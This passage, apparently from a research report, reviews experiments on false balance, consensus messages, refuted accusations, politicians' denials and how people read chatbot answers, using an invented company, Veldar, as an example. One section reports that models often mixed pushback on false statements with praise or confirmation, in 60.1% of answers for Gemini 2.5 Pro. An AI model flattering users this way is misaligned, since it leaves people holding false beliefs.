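| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | about 35% |

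The comments made the economists seem less united on carbon taxes and taxi fares, where they largely agreed, and had little effect on the other two issues. This narrowing of the perceived difference between high and low agreement was again small, explaining about 3% of the variation in people's answers that other factors in the experiment left unexplained. It was significant for two of the three questions but not for the prediction about 20 further economists. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on carbon taxes or taxi fares to guide government policy. Whether the count came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

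Koehler offers several explanations for this but did not test them. People may forget that somebody hand-picked a comment because it was unusual. Two opposed comments may suggest two camps of similar size, or the conflict may make people feel less sure in general.

Koehler's experiments show that an exact count doesn't cancel the effect of clashing comments. Everyone who read the comments also saw the count, so the experiments don't measure how much worse people would have done without it.

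### How well a weight-of-evidence statement works

Imundo and Rapp compared people who read a statement of the broader expert consensus after contrarian arguments about climate change with people who didn't. Among those who read the statement, belief in climate change and estimates of expert agreement did not fall, and sometimes rose. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes their conclusion that a strong statement of the evidence "may be a promising way" for journalists to convey expert agreement.

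Cook and colleagues found that people who read about several studies reporting 97% agreement before reading the balanced article put the agreement at 86.1% on average, compared with 63.5% for those who read the article alone. Another group first read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public, which didn't include the actual level of agreement. Their average was 70.0%, about the same as that of people who had read nothing, so the explanation offset the article's effect but didn't raise estimates further.

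In *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found that telling readers how experts are divided between competing claims could remove some of the uncertainty that lopsided disputes create.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw a count and comments with people who saw only the count, which measured the distortion that remained despite the count. Cook and colleagues compared people who read a balanced article with and without information about the consensus, which measured how much that information helped. The average guess rose from 63.5% to 86.1%, a large improvement that still left it about 11 points too low. Cook's team had no group that read only the consensus information, so their figures don't show whether the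 article caused any of that shortfall, though Koehler's results suggest that it could have.

The disagreement with Schmid and colleagues is more substantial. Their three experiments, with 101, 390 and 396 participants, tested whether an audience would infer the weight of evidence from the number of people on each side. German university students read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate with either three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. The debate made students less willing to get vaccinated, and the five-to-one panel didn't reliably reduce this effect, even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke. Inattention alone doesn't explain the result, since at least 80% of students in the second and third experiments remembered the exact number of advocates.

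A written warning about false balance worked better, although it didn't indicate whether the coming debate was falsely balanced. In both experiments that used it, the warning reduced the damage to students' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude to the vaccine in only one. Having an advocate answer the opponent's claims had a larger effect than the warning, explaining two to seven times as much of the variance in intention and confidence.

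So people can notice a majority without drawing the intended conclusion from it. An AI model that cites five sources for one position and one for the other, and leaves the user to infer which is better supported, may be making the same mistake as the television producer. A model should state the weight of evidence explicitly and answer the specific claim. Precise wording may also help, since Koehler cites research by Kortenkamp and Basten in which a vaguer statement that an expert held a minority view did not fully remove the effect of false balance.

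### How much a consensus message changes

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022) combines 43 experiments that compared people told about a scientific consensus with people who weren't. Most were about climate change, eight about genetically modified food and two about vaccines. A single message raised perceived consensus by g = 0.55 and belief in the fact itself by g = 0.12.

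Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves, then at g = 0.55 a random person who saw the message gives a higher answer than a random person who didn't about 65% of the time. At g = 0.12 the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If answers varied as much as they did in Cook's control group, 0.55 would add about 12 percentage points to the average estimate of scientists' agreement, while 0.12 would add only 0.1 to an average score of 3.40 for acceptance of human-caused warming. A consensus message therefore mostly corrects what people think scientists believe and only slightly changes what they believe themselves, though a change that small could matter over a large audience.

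The larger figure may be too high, since it fell to 0.46 when the analysts left out three extreme results. Experiments with plans registered in advance averaged 0.36 for perceived consensus and 0.08 for belief, compared with 0.60 and 0.13 for the rest, although chance could explain the difference. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight fall in perceived consensus to a very large rise.

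Another worry is that someone who has just read "97%" can repeat the number without believing it, or give the answer the researcher seems to want. The preprint *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions.

The analysts also excluded experiments that exposed people to misinformation as well as the consensus message. Their averages therefore apply to a consensus message on its own. A weighed answer has to include the opposing claim, so it may have a smaller effect.

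A statement of expert consensus also has to work as one or two sentences among many. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested this with an article about climate change making beer more expensive. They added two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end for some of their 1,048 participants. The addition raised participants' estimates of how much scientists agree about as much as a statement shown alone did, but it did not affect other attitudes to climate change. Participants had to keep the article open for at least a minute, which is probably longer than many users spend on a chatbot's answer.

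### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A direct attack on the consensus can undo some of the effect of a weight-of-evidence statement. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a reanalysis by Logemann and colleagues of two American experiments. The misinformation was a petition that supposedly showed thousands of scientists rejecting human-caused climate change. In the experiment with 207 people, it lowered estimates of scientific agreement even though participants had just read an accurate consensus message. In the other, with 755 people and no such message, it also reduced worry about climate change and support for action. Cook's balanced article, by contrast, only implied that scientists disagreed. A weight-of-evidence statement may therefore keep more of its effect when it appears with an opposing view than when someone disputes the statement itself.

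*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) tested people who already disagreed with the experts, in three experiments with 1,124 homeopathy supporters. Participants read about the scientific consensus that the evidence as a whole shows homeopathy works no better than a placebo, and about individual studies in its favour. The third experiment added a group that read only about the consensus, and more people gave up their belief in this group than in any other. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth presented the favourable studies first, then asked people to rate how trustworthy the science was before telling them about the consensus. The researchers think people found the science harder to dismiss when they had just called it trustworthy. Without that question, the order of the two messages made no significant difference, much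 as in Koehler's experiment on economists.

Mentioning the favourable studies therefore made the message less persuasive. That is a poor reason to leave them out, because a reader who found them later could fairly feel misled.

Researchers have also begun to test consensus messages outside online surveys. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested them on the doorsteps of 158 US residents and found that the messages shifted beliefs. The study is small, but it is a useful check on results from paid online participants.

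### Applying the results to accusations

Nearly all of these experiments depend on knowing how many experts hold each view. Such a count rarely exists for an accusation, so a model has no percentage to report and researchers can't check readers' impressions against a correct answer.

The findings apply more directly to technical questions within an accusation. Suppose almost all fire engineers think a jammed thermostat of Veldar's design can start a fire, and Veldar hires one who disagrees. An answer that quotes one engineer from each side could make the profession look divided. Koehler's results suggest that readers would keep some of that impression even if the answer also stated what share of engineers held each view.

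A reader who accepts the sentence about Veldar, "the evidence that it knew is strong", is trusting the model's own reading of a test report rather than a count of many people's independent judgments, such as "93% of economists agree". None of these experiments tested a statement that relies on the model's own reading, so the remedies found by Imundo and Rapp and by Cook's team may not work for it.

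Schmid's experiments most closely resemble a case in which someone makes an accusation. The students knew nothing about the disease beforehand, just as most users know nothing about Veldar, and the opponent of vaccination also attacked the trustworthiness of health authorities. A specific answer reduced the harm. But the researchers had written the debate so that the advocates were right, and they counted persuading fewer people to the opponent's side as a success. When one person accuses a company, the accuser may be telling the truth. A method that always reduced the influence of the outnumbered side would work against a whistleblower like Veldar's engineer, because the company can have several managers deny the charge.

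## Experiments on accusations followed by denials

Counting experts can't settle whether one person took a bribe, so researchers study accusations differently. They usually invent a person and show some readers an accusation against that person. Some of those readers also see a reply. The researchers then compare both groups' opinions of the person with those of people who never saw the accusation. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested headlines about wrongdoing worded as assertions, questions or denials. In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler cite that work as evidence that suggestive questions and claims do damage. Their own experiment tested how much of the damage a denial can repair.

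### A senator who resigned without explanation

In October 2012, 1,000 Americans read a series of short news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional state senator in Alaska who had suddenly resigned. A control group learned only that he had resigned and would not comment. The other three groups also read rumours linking his resignation to the indictment of a property developer, one of his largest donors. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the developer had implicated Swensen in bribery, and someone had seen a member of his staff shredding documents.

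One of these three groups read no reply to the rumours. Another read that Swensen had denied them and produced a letter from prosecutors stating that he faced no charges and was not under investigation. The last group read the same denial and letter, and also read that he had left because a university had hired him as its president weeks earlier, which he could not announce until the current president stepped down. Everyone then did word puzzles to clear their short-term memory before giving their opinions. The table shows the averages from the main analysis.

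| What people read | Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6, higher is better) | Belief that he took bribes or broke the law (1 to 5) | Belief that he resigned over a bribery investigation (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation only | 2.75 | 2.86 | not asked |
| Rumours | 2.17 | 3.65 | 3.46 |
| Rumours, denial and letter | 2.36 | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| Rumours, denial, letter and new job | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.87 |

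The rumours lowered Swensen's favourability by 0.58 points. People who also read the denial and the letter still rated him 0.39 points lower than the control group did. His reply therefore recovered about a third of the loss, and that recovery could have been due to chance. Nyhan and Reifler detected no remaining damage to his favourability among people who learned of the new job, and no increase in their belief that he had broken the law.

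Weighting the answers to match the US population weakened the results. He then lost 0.52 points from the rumours alone, 0.41 with the denial and letter, and 0.20 with the new job as well. The 0.20 loss was not significantly different from zero, but the new job's advantage over the letter alone was not significant either. The new job still reduced belief in his guilt significantly more than the letter did.

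Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that a university presidency might also make people like a politician more, but it's less clear why it would make bribery seem less likely. People who read the explanation still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" that Swensen had resigned because of an investigation.

The experiment's design comes from psychological research on how people explain events. In the classic version, people read that a warehouse burned down and that someone had carelessly stored flammable chemicals there. They then learn that there were no chemicals. Many accept this and still blame the chemicals for the fire, because the correction removes a fact without replacing the explanation they built on it. When they learn that arson caused the fire, they can replace that explanation. Similarly, Swensen's new job explained why he had left, but the prosecutors' letter did not.

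The group given the denial and letter saw something close to a side-by-side answer, with slightly better evidence for the accused than such answers usually contain. The result suggests that adding "he denies it" would not restore an innocent person's reputation. An alternative explanation might do so, but a guilty politician can invent one too, and the experiment gave people no way to check whether the university had hired Swensen.

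It may also have been reasonable for people to remain suspicious. A letter stating that prosecutors are not investigating someone doesn't prove that he never took a bribe. To show that an accusation has more influence than it should, researchers need to use one that readers know is false.

### Accusations that readers know are false

*Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, by Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, describes an experiment Michael Cobb ran in 2007. Participants read an article implying that a fictional politician had broken campaign finance law. A later article explained that somebody else had made an accounting error and that there had been no violation. Participants accepted that the politician was completely innocent, but still rated him lower than people who had never read the accusation did.

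Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found the same kind of lasting effect in three experiments and called it a "belief echo". It occurred even when the correction came immediately, which Thorson describes as the gold standard of journalistic fact-checking. An AI model that puts a refutation right after an accusation uses the same method.

The most detailed measurements come from Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They based the stories of 27 invented candidates on real politicians who had been falsely accused of offenses ranging from bribery to sexual harassment. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. For a third of the candidates, the posts were an accusation and then a refutation from a reputable news source. For another third, they were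 an accusation and then a neutral post. For the rest, both posts were neutral. Participants rated each candidate from 0 to 100 right after reading the posts and again 20 to 30 minutes later. In the second experiment, 402 of the 517 participants also returned two days later.

The table shows the drop in ratings compared with candidates whom nobody had accused. Cohen's d is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drop across participants. The figures for accusations without a refutation come from the study's *Supplemental Information (SI)*. The last column is calculated from the study's statistical model, which accounts for how much people liked each candidate beforehand.

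| When people rated the candidates | Drop after a refuted accusation (d) | Drop after an unrefuted accusation (d) | Share of the damage the refutation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, experiment 1 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 74% |
| Immediately, experiment 2 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 76% |
| After a short delay, experiment 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 56% |
| After a short delay, experiment 2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 60% |
| Two days later, experiment 2 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 61% |

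If the drops in ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of people gave cleared candidates a lower average rating than candidates nobody had accused, and a d of 0.27 means that about 61% did. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50%. For an unrefuted accusation, the figure was over 90% at first and about 74% two days later.

A refutation therefore undid most of the damage, and leaving one out was by far the worse mistake. But some harm remained, and it affected people's choices as well as their ratings. In an early pilot with 150 people, participants rated cleared candidates 52.9 out of 100 on average and candidates nobody had accused 62.2. When participants chose between one of each, they picked the cleared candidate 46.7% of the time, a small disadvantage but large enough to matter in a close election.

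Cohen and colleagues had written strong refutations that explained how each accusation had arisen from a misunderstanding or a deliberate lie, so weak refutations don't seem to explain the remaining harm. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it either. Cleared candidates still got lower ratings when the researchers counted only the cases in which people later recognised every post they had read. After two days, though, people did remember accusations better than similar neutral posts, while they remembered refutations no better than neutral posts.

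The effect was larger among younger people, people who said they trusted their intuition, and people who knew less about how social media works. Republicans and Democrats did not differ, probably because the stories contained few partisan clues.

Cobb and colleagues think people correct too much for false praise of politicians and too little for false accusations. In their experiment with 253 students, people who read a biography of a fictional politician gave him an average of 6.6 out of 10. Those who also read that he had sponsored a bill to provide free college tuition gave him 7.1. When a newspaper then apologised for crediting the wrong politician, his average fell to 5.8. A model that praises someone and then retracts the praise may leave them worse off than if it had never mentioned it.

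### Studies in which the accused recovered

Not every study finds lasting damage. In each of the three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), roughly 300 people formed an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about him. Most were ordinary, such as that he liked singing in the car, but one accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog hard in the head, or cutting down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree while they were out. Some participants later read a retraction, for example that John "did NOT have an affair".

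Without a retraction, the accusation of an affair lowered John's score on a seven-point likability scale by 0.74 points, and the accusation of tree-felling lowered it by 0.69. After a retraction, the researchers detected no harm from either accusation. Only the dog-kicking accusation still had a detectable effect after a retraction, lowering the score by 0.31 points, compared with 1.51 without one. Mickelberg and colleagues also describe earlier experiments, by their own group and by Ecker and Rodricks, in which retractions fully undid the damage to people's impressions of an invented person. In one of them, a student was falsely accused of slapping his girlfriend.

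Psychologists have also measured reactions that people don't deliberately report. SPSP's *Can we undo our first impressions* describes experiments in which participants who had stopped believing a false first impression of someone still reacted to that person's photograph as if it were true. But according to *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People*, even these reactions can change very quickly if the new evidence is believable and reveals enough about the person.

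Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, studied false claims that were circulating during the 2020 US election. In eight experiments with 17,681 people, some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and others saw neither. Seeing only the claim raised people's confidence in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a fact-check lowered confidence by 10.5 points, leaving people better informed than if they had seen nothing. About two thirds of the effect on belief remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks.

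The claims and the fact-checks each changed people's feelings about the politicians and groups in the claims by less than half a point out of 100 on average. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a fact-check can restore a damaged reputation, because the claims had done almost no damage.

### Why the results differ

People already had opinions of most of the targets that Coppock and colleagues studied. For example, one false claim was that Amy Coney Barrett, then a US Supreme Court nominee, had made homophobic remarks. Most Americans who saw it had probably already heard a lot about her, so one more claim made little difference. The candidates in the study by Cohen and colleagues each had only a short biography and two posts, so the accusation was much of what anyone knew about them.

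Chatbot users ask about both well-known and obscure people. A false accusation against a president may hardly affect what a user thinks of him. A schoolteacher is more like the invented candidates, because the model's answer may be nearly everything the user ever reads about that teacher.

The disagreement over invented people is partly a matter of measurement. In Mickelberg and colleagues' affair experiment, the retraction left a loss of 0.15 points out of an original 0.74. In the dog experiment, it left 0.31 out of 1.51. About a fifth of the damage remained in each case, so the two results are much closer than "no effect" and "an effect" suggest. In the tree experiment, however, no damage remained. About a quarter remained immediately after the refutations that Cohen's team used.

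An experiment with 100 people in each group can easily miss a harm of that size. Together, the three experiments gave an average remaining loss of 0.13 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09. The researchers conclude that the evidence is inconclusive and that the true effect may be very small. The senator experiment could also have missed a small remaining harm, because its margin of error allows for about a fifth of the original damage to Swensen's favourability to have remained after people learned of his new job.

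Some differences may be real. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the effect of an accusation is harder to undo when it fits a stereotype. People tend to expect politicians to be corrupt, but have no special reason to expect a man called John to cut down trees. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, Thorson's belief echo appeared only when the participant opposed the politician's party. Their own group also found that a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting opinions of a patient after a clear retraction. Suspicion of large companies might have the same effect on a charge against Veldar, though none of these experiments tested an accusation against a company.

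Attention may also matter. Participants judging John thought about one man for several minutes, whereas those judging candidates had to track 27. Cohen's team think that people with so much to follow have less capacity to revise each impression, and that this is closer to how people read social media. Someone asking a chatbot about one accusation probably falls between the two.

Together, the studies suggest that an uncorrected accusation against an unfamiliar person does substantial harm, and that a clear refutation usually removes most of it. In some cases part of the harm remains, and researchers can't yet predict which ones.

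### What a correction needs to contain

In experiments that included 429 Dutch adults, corrections reduced belief in the false claim more than belief in what people had inferred from it. Someone who reads that the company Veldar hid a fault may infer that its managers are callous. If shipping records later show that the company replaced the part in time, that refutes the claim about the fault but doesn't address the managers' character. A good correction might therefore add that the managers had acted promptly.

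The form of the correction also matters. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) compared how people respond to learning that earlier information was wrong with how they respond to new evidence that should change their minds equally. People updated their beliefs about a third less after the retraction. So it may help to follow "the engineer withdrew the claim" with "dated records show that Veldar replaced the thermostat in January 2021", if both are true.

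The source of a correction affects how far people trust it. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed people simulated Twitter feeds and found that their beliefs became more accurate when a news outlet retracted its own story than when other people questioned it. The outlet lost some of its audience's trust, which helps to explain why such retractions are rare. Retracting a story therefore goes against an outlet's interest, whereas an accused person has an interest in denying a charge. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, suspected that a vested interest of this kind may have made experts' retractions less effective in earlier studies. A model should therefore make clear whether the accuser, a court or only the accused has rejected the accusation, rather than writing "the claim has since been disputed",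 which could mean any of the three.

### What repetition adds

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants to measure how much repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer. An answer risks this effect whenever it repeats an accusation to rebut it. The average effect was g = 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to produce larger effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, a random repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a random new one about 60% of the time.

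The researchers call this effect small. It also varied widely with factors such as the type of statement and whether people saw any cue about its truth. The average is for statements in general, so we can't tell from it how much repetition would strengthen an accusation that comes with a refutation. In the studies of refuted accusations, participants who read the accusation once thought better of the accused if they also read a refutation, so fear of repeating an accusation is a poor reason to leave out the refutation.

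A model needs to state the accusation clearly only once. It can then write about the test report or the shipping records without restating the charge. Otherwise, a long answer might repeat the accusation in the opening, a heading and the summary.

### When a denial helps the guilty

The people harmed in the experiments described so far were all innocent or favoured by the evidence. In other experiments, people who were guilty, or probably guilty, often benefited from denying the charge.

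Researchers showed over 10,000 American adults a fictional news story accusing a congressman, John Miller, of sexual misconduct. The charge ranged from a consensual affair to rape, and Miller either apologised or denied everything and called the story ridiculous. Support for his resignation was lower when he denied the charge than when he apologised, by 5.5 points for an affair and 18.6 points for rape. An apology confirms that the story is true, so this comparison exaggerates how persuasive a denial is. But denials also helped Miller in a further experiment that compared opinions before and after his response, rather than comparing denials with apologies.

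In the last experiment, 1,244 people also received evidence supporting the accusation. A denial after the evidence made people about 7 points less convinced that the politician was guilty and lowered support for his resignation by about 4 points. When the evidence followed the denial and exposed it as a lie, support for resignation was only about 1 point higher than among people who saw the evidence without a denial, so a guilty politician risked very little by lying.

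The University of Kansas' *Study examines effectiveness of politicians’ public denials amid corruption accusations* (2026) describes an online experiment in Brazil in which the political scientists Sofia Vera and Nara Pavão tested three ways of denying corruption. The accused politician pointed to a record of integrity, complained of a political witch hunt, or dismissed the evidence as too weak. All three denials improved the politician's image and electoral prospects, particularly among partisan participants. Only the claim about weak evidence addresses the accusation, and readers would need to see the evidence to judge it. An AI model that quotes the complaint of a witch hunt as "the other side" gives the politician the benefit of a rebuttal even though the complaint doesn't answer the accusation.

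A politician can also call a true story fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives a liar the "liar's dividend". Researchers measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults, using real embarrassing or offensive remarks by four former politicians. Participants read the remarks or watched them on video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, either by arguing that nobody can tell what is true any more or by blaming political opponents.

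When participants had only read the remarks, both responses raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly more favourable. An ordinary denial, tested separately, did not do significantly worse than a claim of misinformation, so the gain may come more from denying the accusation than from calling it fake news.

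These results are hard to reconcile with Swensen's. Swensen's denial came with a letter from prosecutors and raised his average by 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The false claims of misinformation came with no evidence and raised the answer to one question about support by up to 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The comparison is rough because the questions, politicians and accusations were different, but it doesn't suggest that readers reward honest denials more than dishonest ones. Most readers can't tell whether a bare denial is honest, so it can help an innocent person too little and a guilty one too much. As the earlier calculation showed, it should rarely change readers' minds much either way.

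Calling a story fake worked much less well against video than against text. It produced a detectable gain in only one of four video tests, perhaps because people find video hard to dismiss, although the politicians' wording also differed slightly between the video and written versions. The written stories were transcripts of the same clips, so a chatbot that describes a recording in words gives users evidence that a false denial undermines more easily. Linking to the recording might help, but the experiments did not test that.

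In one of the five experiments, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim that the story was fake. Among them, the politician's gain fell from only 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can report a false denial without helping the politician who made it, as long as the answer also states what the evidence shows.

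## Experiments with people reading a chatbot's answer

No experiment appears to have directly tested how people judge a named person or company after a chatbot repeats an accusation against them, with or without a denial. The closest experiments were about climate change, exam questions, COVID-19, economics and conspiracy theories. Some measured whether people trusted a chatbot or found it fair, and others whether their beliefs became more accurate. The answers people found fairest were often not the ones that corrected their mistakes.

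### Infobot and the appeal of balance

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four led to summaries of mainstream stories and four to summaries of alternative ones. Two of the alternative stories alleged a secret agenda or plot by powerful people. Participants had to read at least four summaries.

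The first study compared 84 US adults who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who hardly believed in them. The believers rated their trust in Infobot at 5.48 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.39 for the others, and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. The researchers had predicted the opposite. A second study sorted 58 people by their belief in conspiracies about climate change and found a similar gap, with average ratings of 5.54 and 4.54.

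In the first study, believers spent less time than other participants on three of the four mainstream summaries, including one on which they averaged 13 seconds and the other participants averaged 30. They may have skimmed what they disagreed with. But they also spent less time on one of the alternative summaries, and they tended to be younger, so they may just have read faster. A malfunction in the online survey prevented the researchers from checking this in the second study.

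The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs about the climate became more accurate. A believer might trust Infobot because it took a hoax story seriously, and become more convinced that climate change is a hoax. The studies also had no comparison chatbot that offered only mainstream stories or explained where most scientists stand, so they can't show that balance earned the trust. Believers may like any new alternative to the established media. The first study's instructions also told participants that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", which may have influenced their ratings.

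Dubey acknowledges the danger of false equivalence, telling Dolan in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (2026) that the feature that made Infobot appealing "could, if applied carelessly, end up legitimising misinformation".

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that compared chatbots with different stances. People trusted a balanced chatbot about as much as one that reinforced their opinion (average trust was 5.49 and 5.17), and trusted both more than one that opposed it (4.56). This is a problem for answers that weigh the evidence, because some of them will tell users that the evidence against a politician they admire is strong.

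People also rated balanced answers more favorably in a much larger study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. More than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them.

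One of these neutral answers gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. That conclusion fairly describes a dispute about values, but the same wording would mislead people about what Veldar's test report recorded. Hall warns that people may see factually wrong answers as neutral and correct ones as slanted. He also suspects that people may perceive bias in a model that says it will just give them the facts, and his team planned to test this.

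### Whether readers notice a correction

A user may treat a false accusation as fact while asking for something else, such as articles about "Veldar's cover-up". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handle false statements presented this way. The researchers took the statements from a standard set of exam questions and wrote prompts in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts were direct questions about whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers.

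The researchers then classified the phrases in the models' answers into four types. Explicit refutation tells the user that the statement is wrong. Indirect pushback softens the correction or attributes the disagreement to someone else, with phrases such as "is contested" or "others argue". The other two types are praise for the statement and confirmation that it is at least partly right. Side-by-side answers use much the same language as indirect pushback, so the results are relevant to accusations.

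When students and professors mentioned a false statement while asking for something else, 65.3% of the models' answers contained some pushback. Models challenged a statement less often when the student attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Typically, fewer than half of the answers that pushed back explicitly refuted the statement. In Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, most of those answers pushed back only indirectly. Across all languages, 29.4% of answers mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreement first. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60.1%.

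The models generally challenged the same statements more when asked directly whether they were true, so they often had the information needed to recognize the errors. Starting a model's answer with "Wait a minute" also increased pushback, in some cases as much as direct questions did. However, some models then challenged true statements more often too. If the same happened with accusations, a model might start rejecting well-founded ones.

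The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, read a model's answer and rated the statement again. Each person did this for five statements, always with the same type of answer. To disguise the purpose of the study, the researchers also asked participants to pick the best search terms from each answer.

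| Type of answer | Example of wording | Whose beliefs reliably became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" | English and German speakers |
| Indirect pushback only | "is controversial" | Nobody's |
| Agreement, then indirect pushback | "insightful", then "others argue" | Chinese speakers |
| Agreement only | "insightful" | Nobody's |

Even after reading an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback alone. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8% and 28.6%. The length of the answers may partly explain why refutations often failed. The models' answers to students and professors averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

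Only about 25 people read each type of answer in each language, so the unexpected result for Chinese speakers needs to be replicated. The researchers also used real answers instead of rewording a single answer in four ways, so the types may have differed in more than their wording. Someone looking for search terms may also miss a correction that a person asking about an accusation would look for. Even so, the English and German results are a reason to put "there is no evidence for this" in the first sentence rather than rely on "this is disputed" further down.

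People can also misread which side a hedged answer supports. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, more often when the response sounded unsure. They had often misunderstood what that position was. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that people became more likely to believe false headlines when an AI fact-check was unsure about them. Misreading the fact-check is one possible explanation.

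Detailed responses with medium confidence changed people's beliefs most, while very confident responses were less likely to make anyone switch sides. The experiment measured movement towards the AI's position, not accuracy. But it suggests that a model can admit doubt about who at Veldar decided to wait and still be persuasive about the test report, if it describes the report in enough detail.

### One verdict or two opposing arguments

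A clear verdict helps people only if it is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people claims that were deliberately hard to check. One group saw only the claims, another also saw relevant passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Of ChatGPT's verdicts, 78% were correct. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

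| What people saw | Where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

Another group saw ChatGPT's argument that the claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false. On claims where ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong, this group was correct 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw the verdict. Where the verdict was right, they did worse than people who saw it. Overall, the opposing arguments were no better than the Wikipedia passages. Presenting both sides protects people from a model's mistakes but reduces how much they benefit when it is right. Each group had only 16 people, and the model is now old, but this trade-off does not depend on the model's age.

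Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar trade-off with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In some sessions, two AI advisers argued opposite sides of a factual claim over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single adviser argued for an assigned position, which was wrong about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with one adviser.

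That comparison favours debate mainly because the single adviser was wrong so often. Pooling the study's figures shows that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser argue for the truth, and about 37% of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. On these figures, if a single adviser is right on a share *p* of claims, people's expected accuracy is 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) per cent. This is higher than the 70% they achieved after debates only if the adviser is right on more than about 70% of claims.

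The threshold is only a rough guide, because people might respond differently to an adviser that chose its own position and admitted its doubts. But it explains why the best format depends on the accusation. A model can probably do better than 70% when it reports what a court document contains. It may do much worse when it guesses whether a manager lied, so giving the arguments on each side would be safer in that case.

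Debate is also very different from a side-by-side answer, because the AI advisers cited sources and responded to each other's points. In a debate about Veldar, one adviser would presumably have brought up the test report, and the other would have had to explain it.

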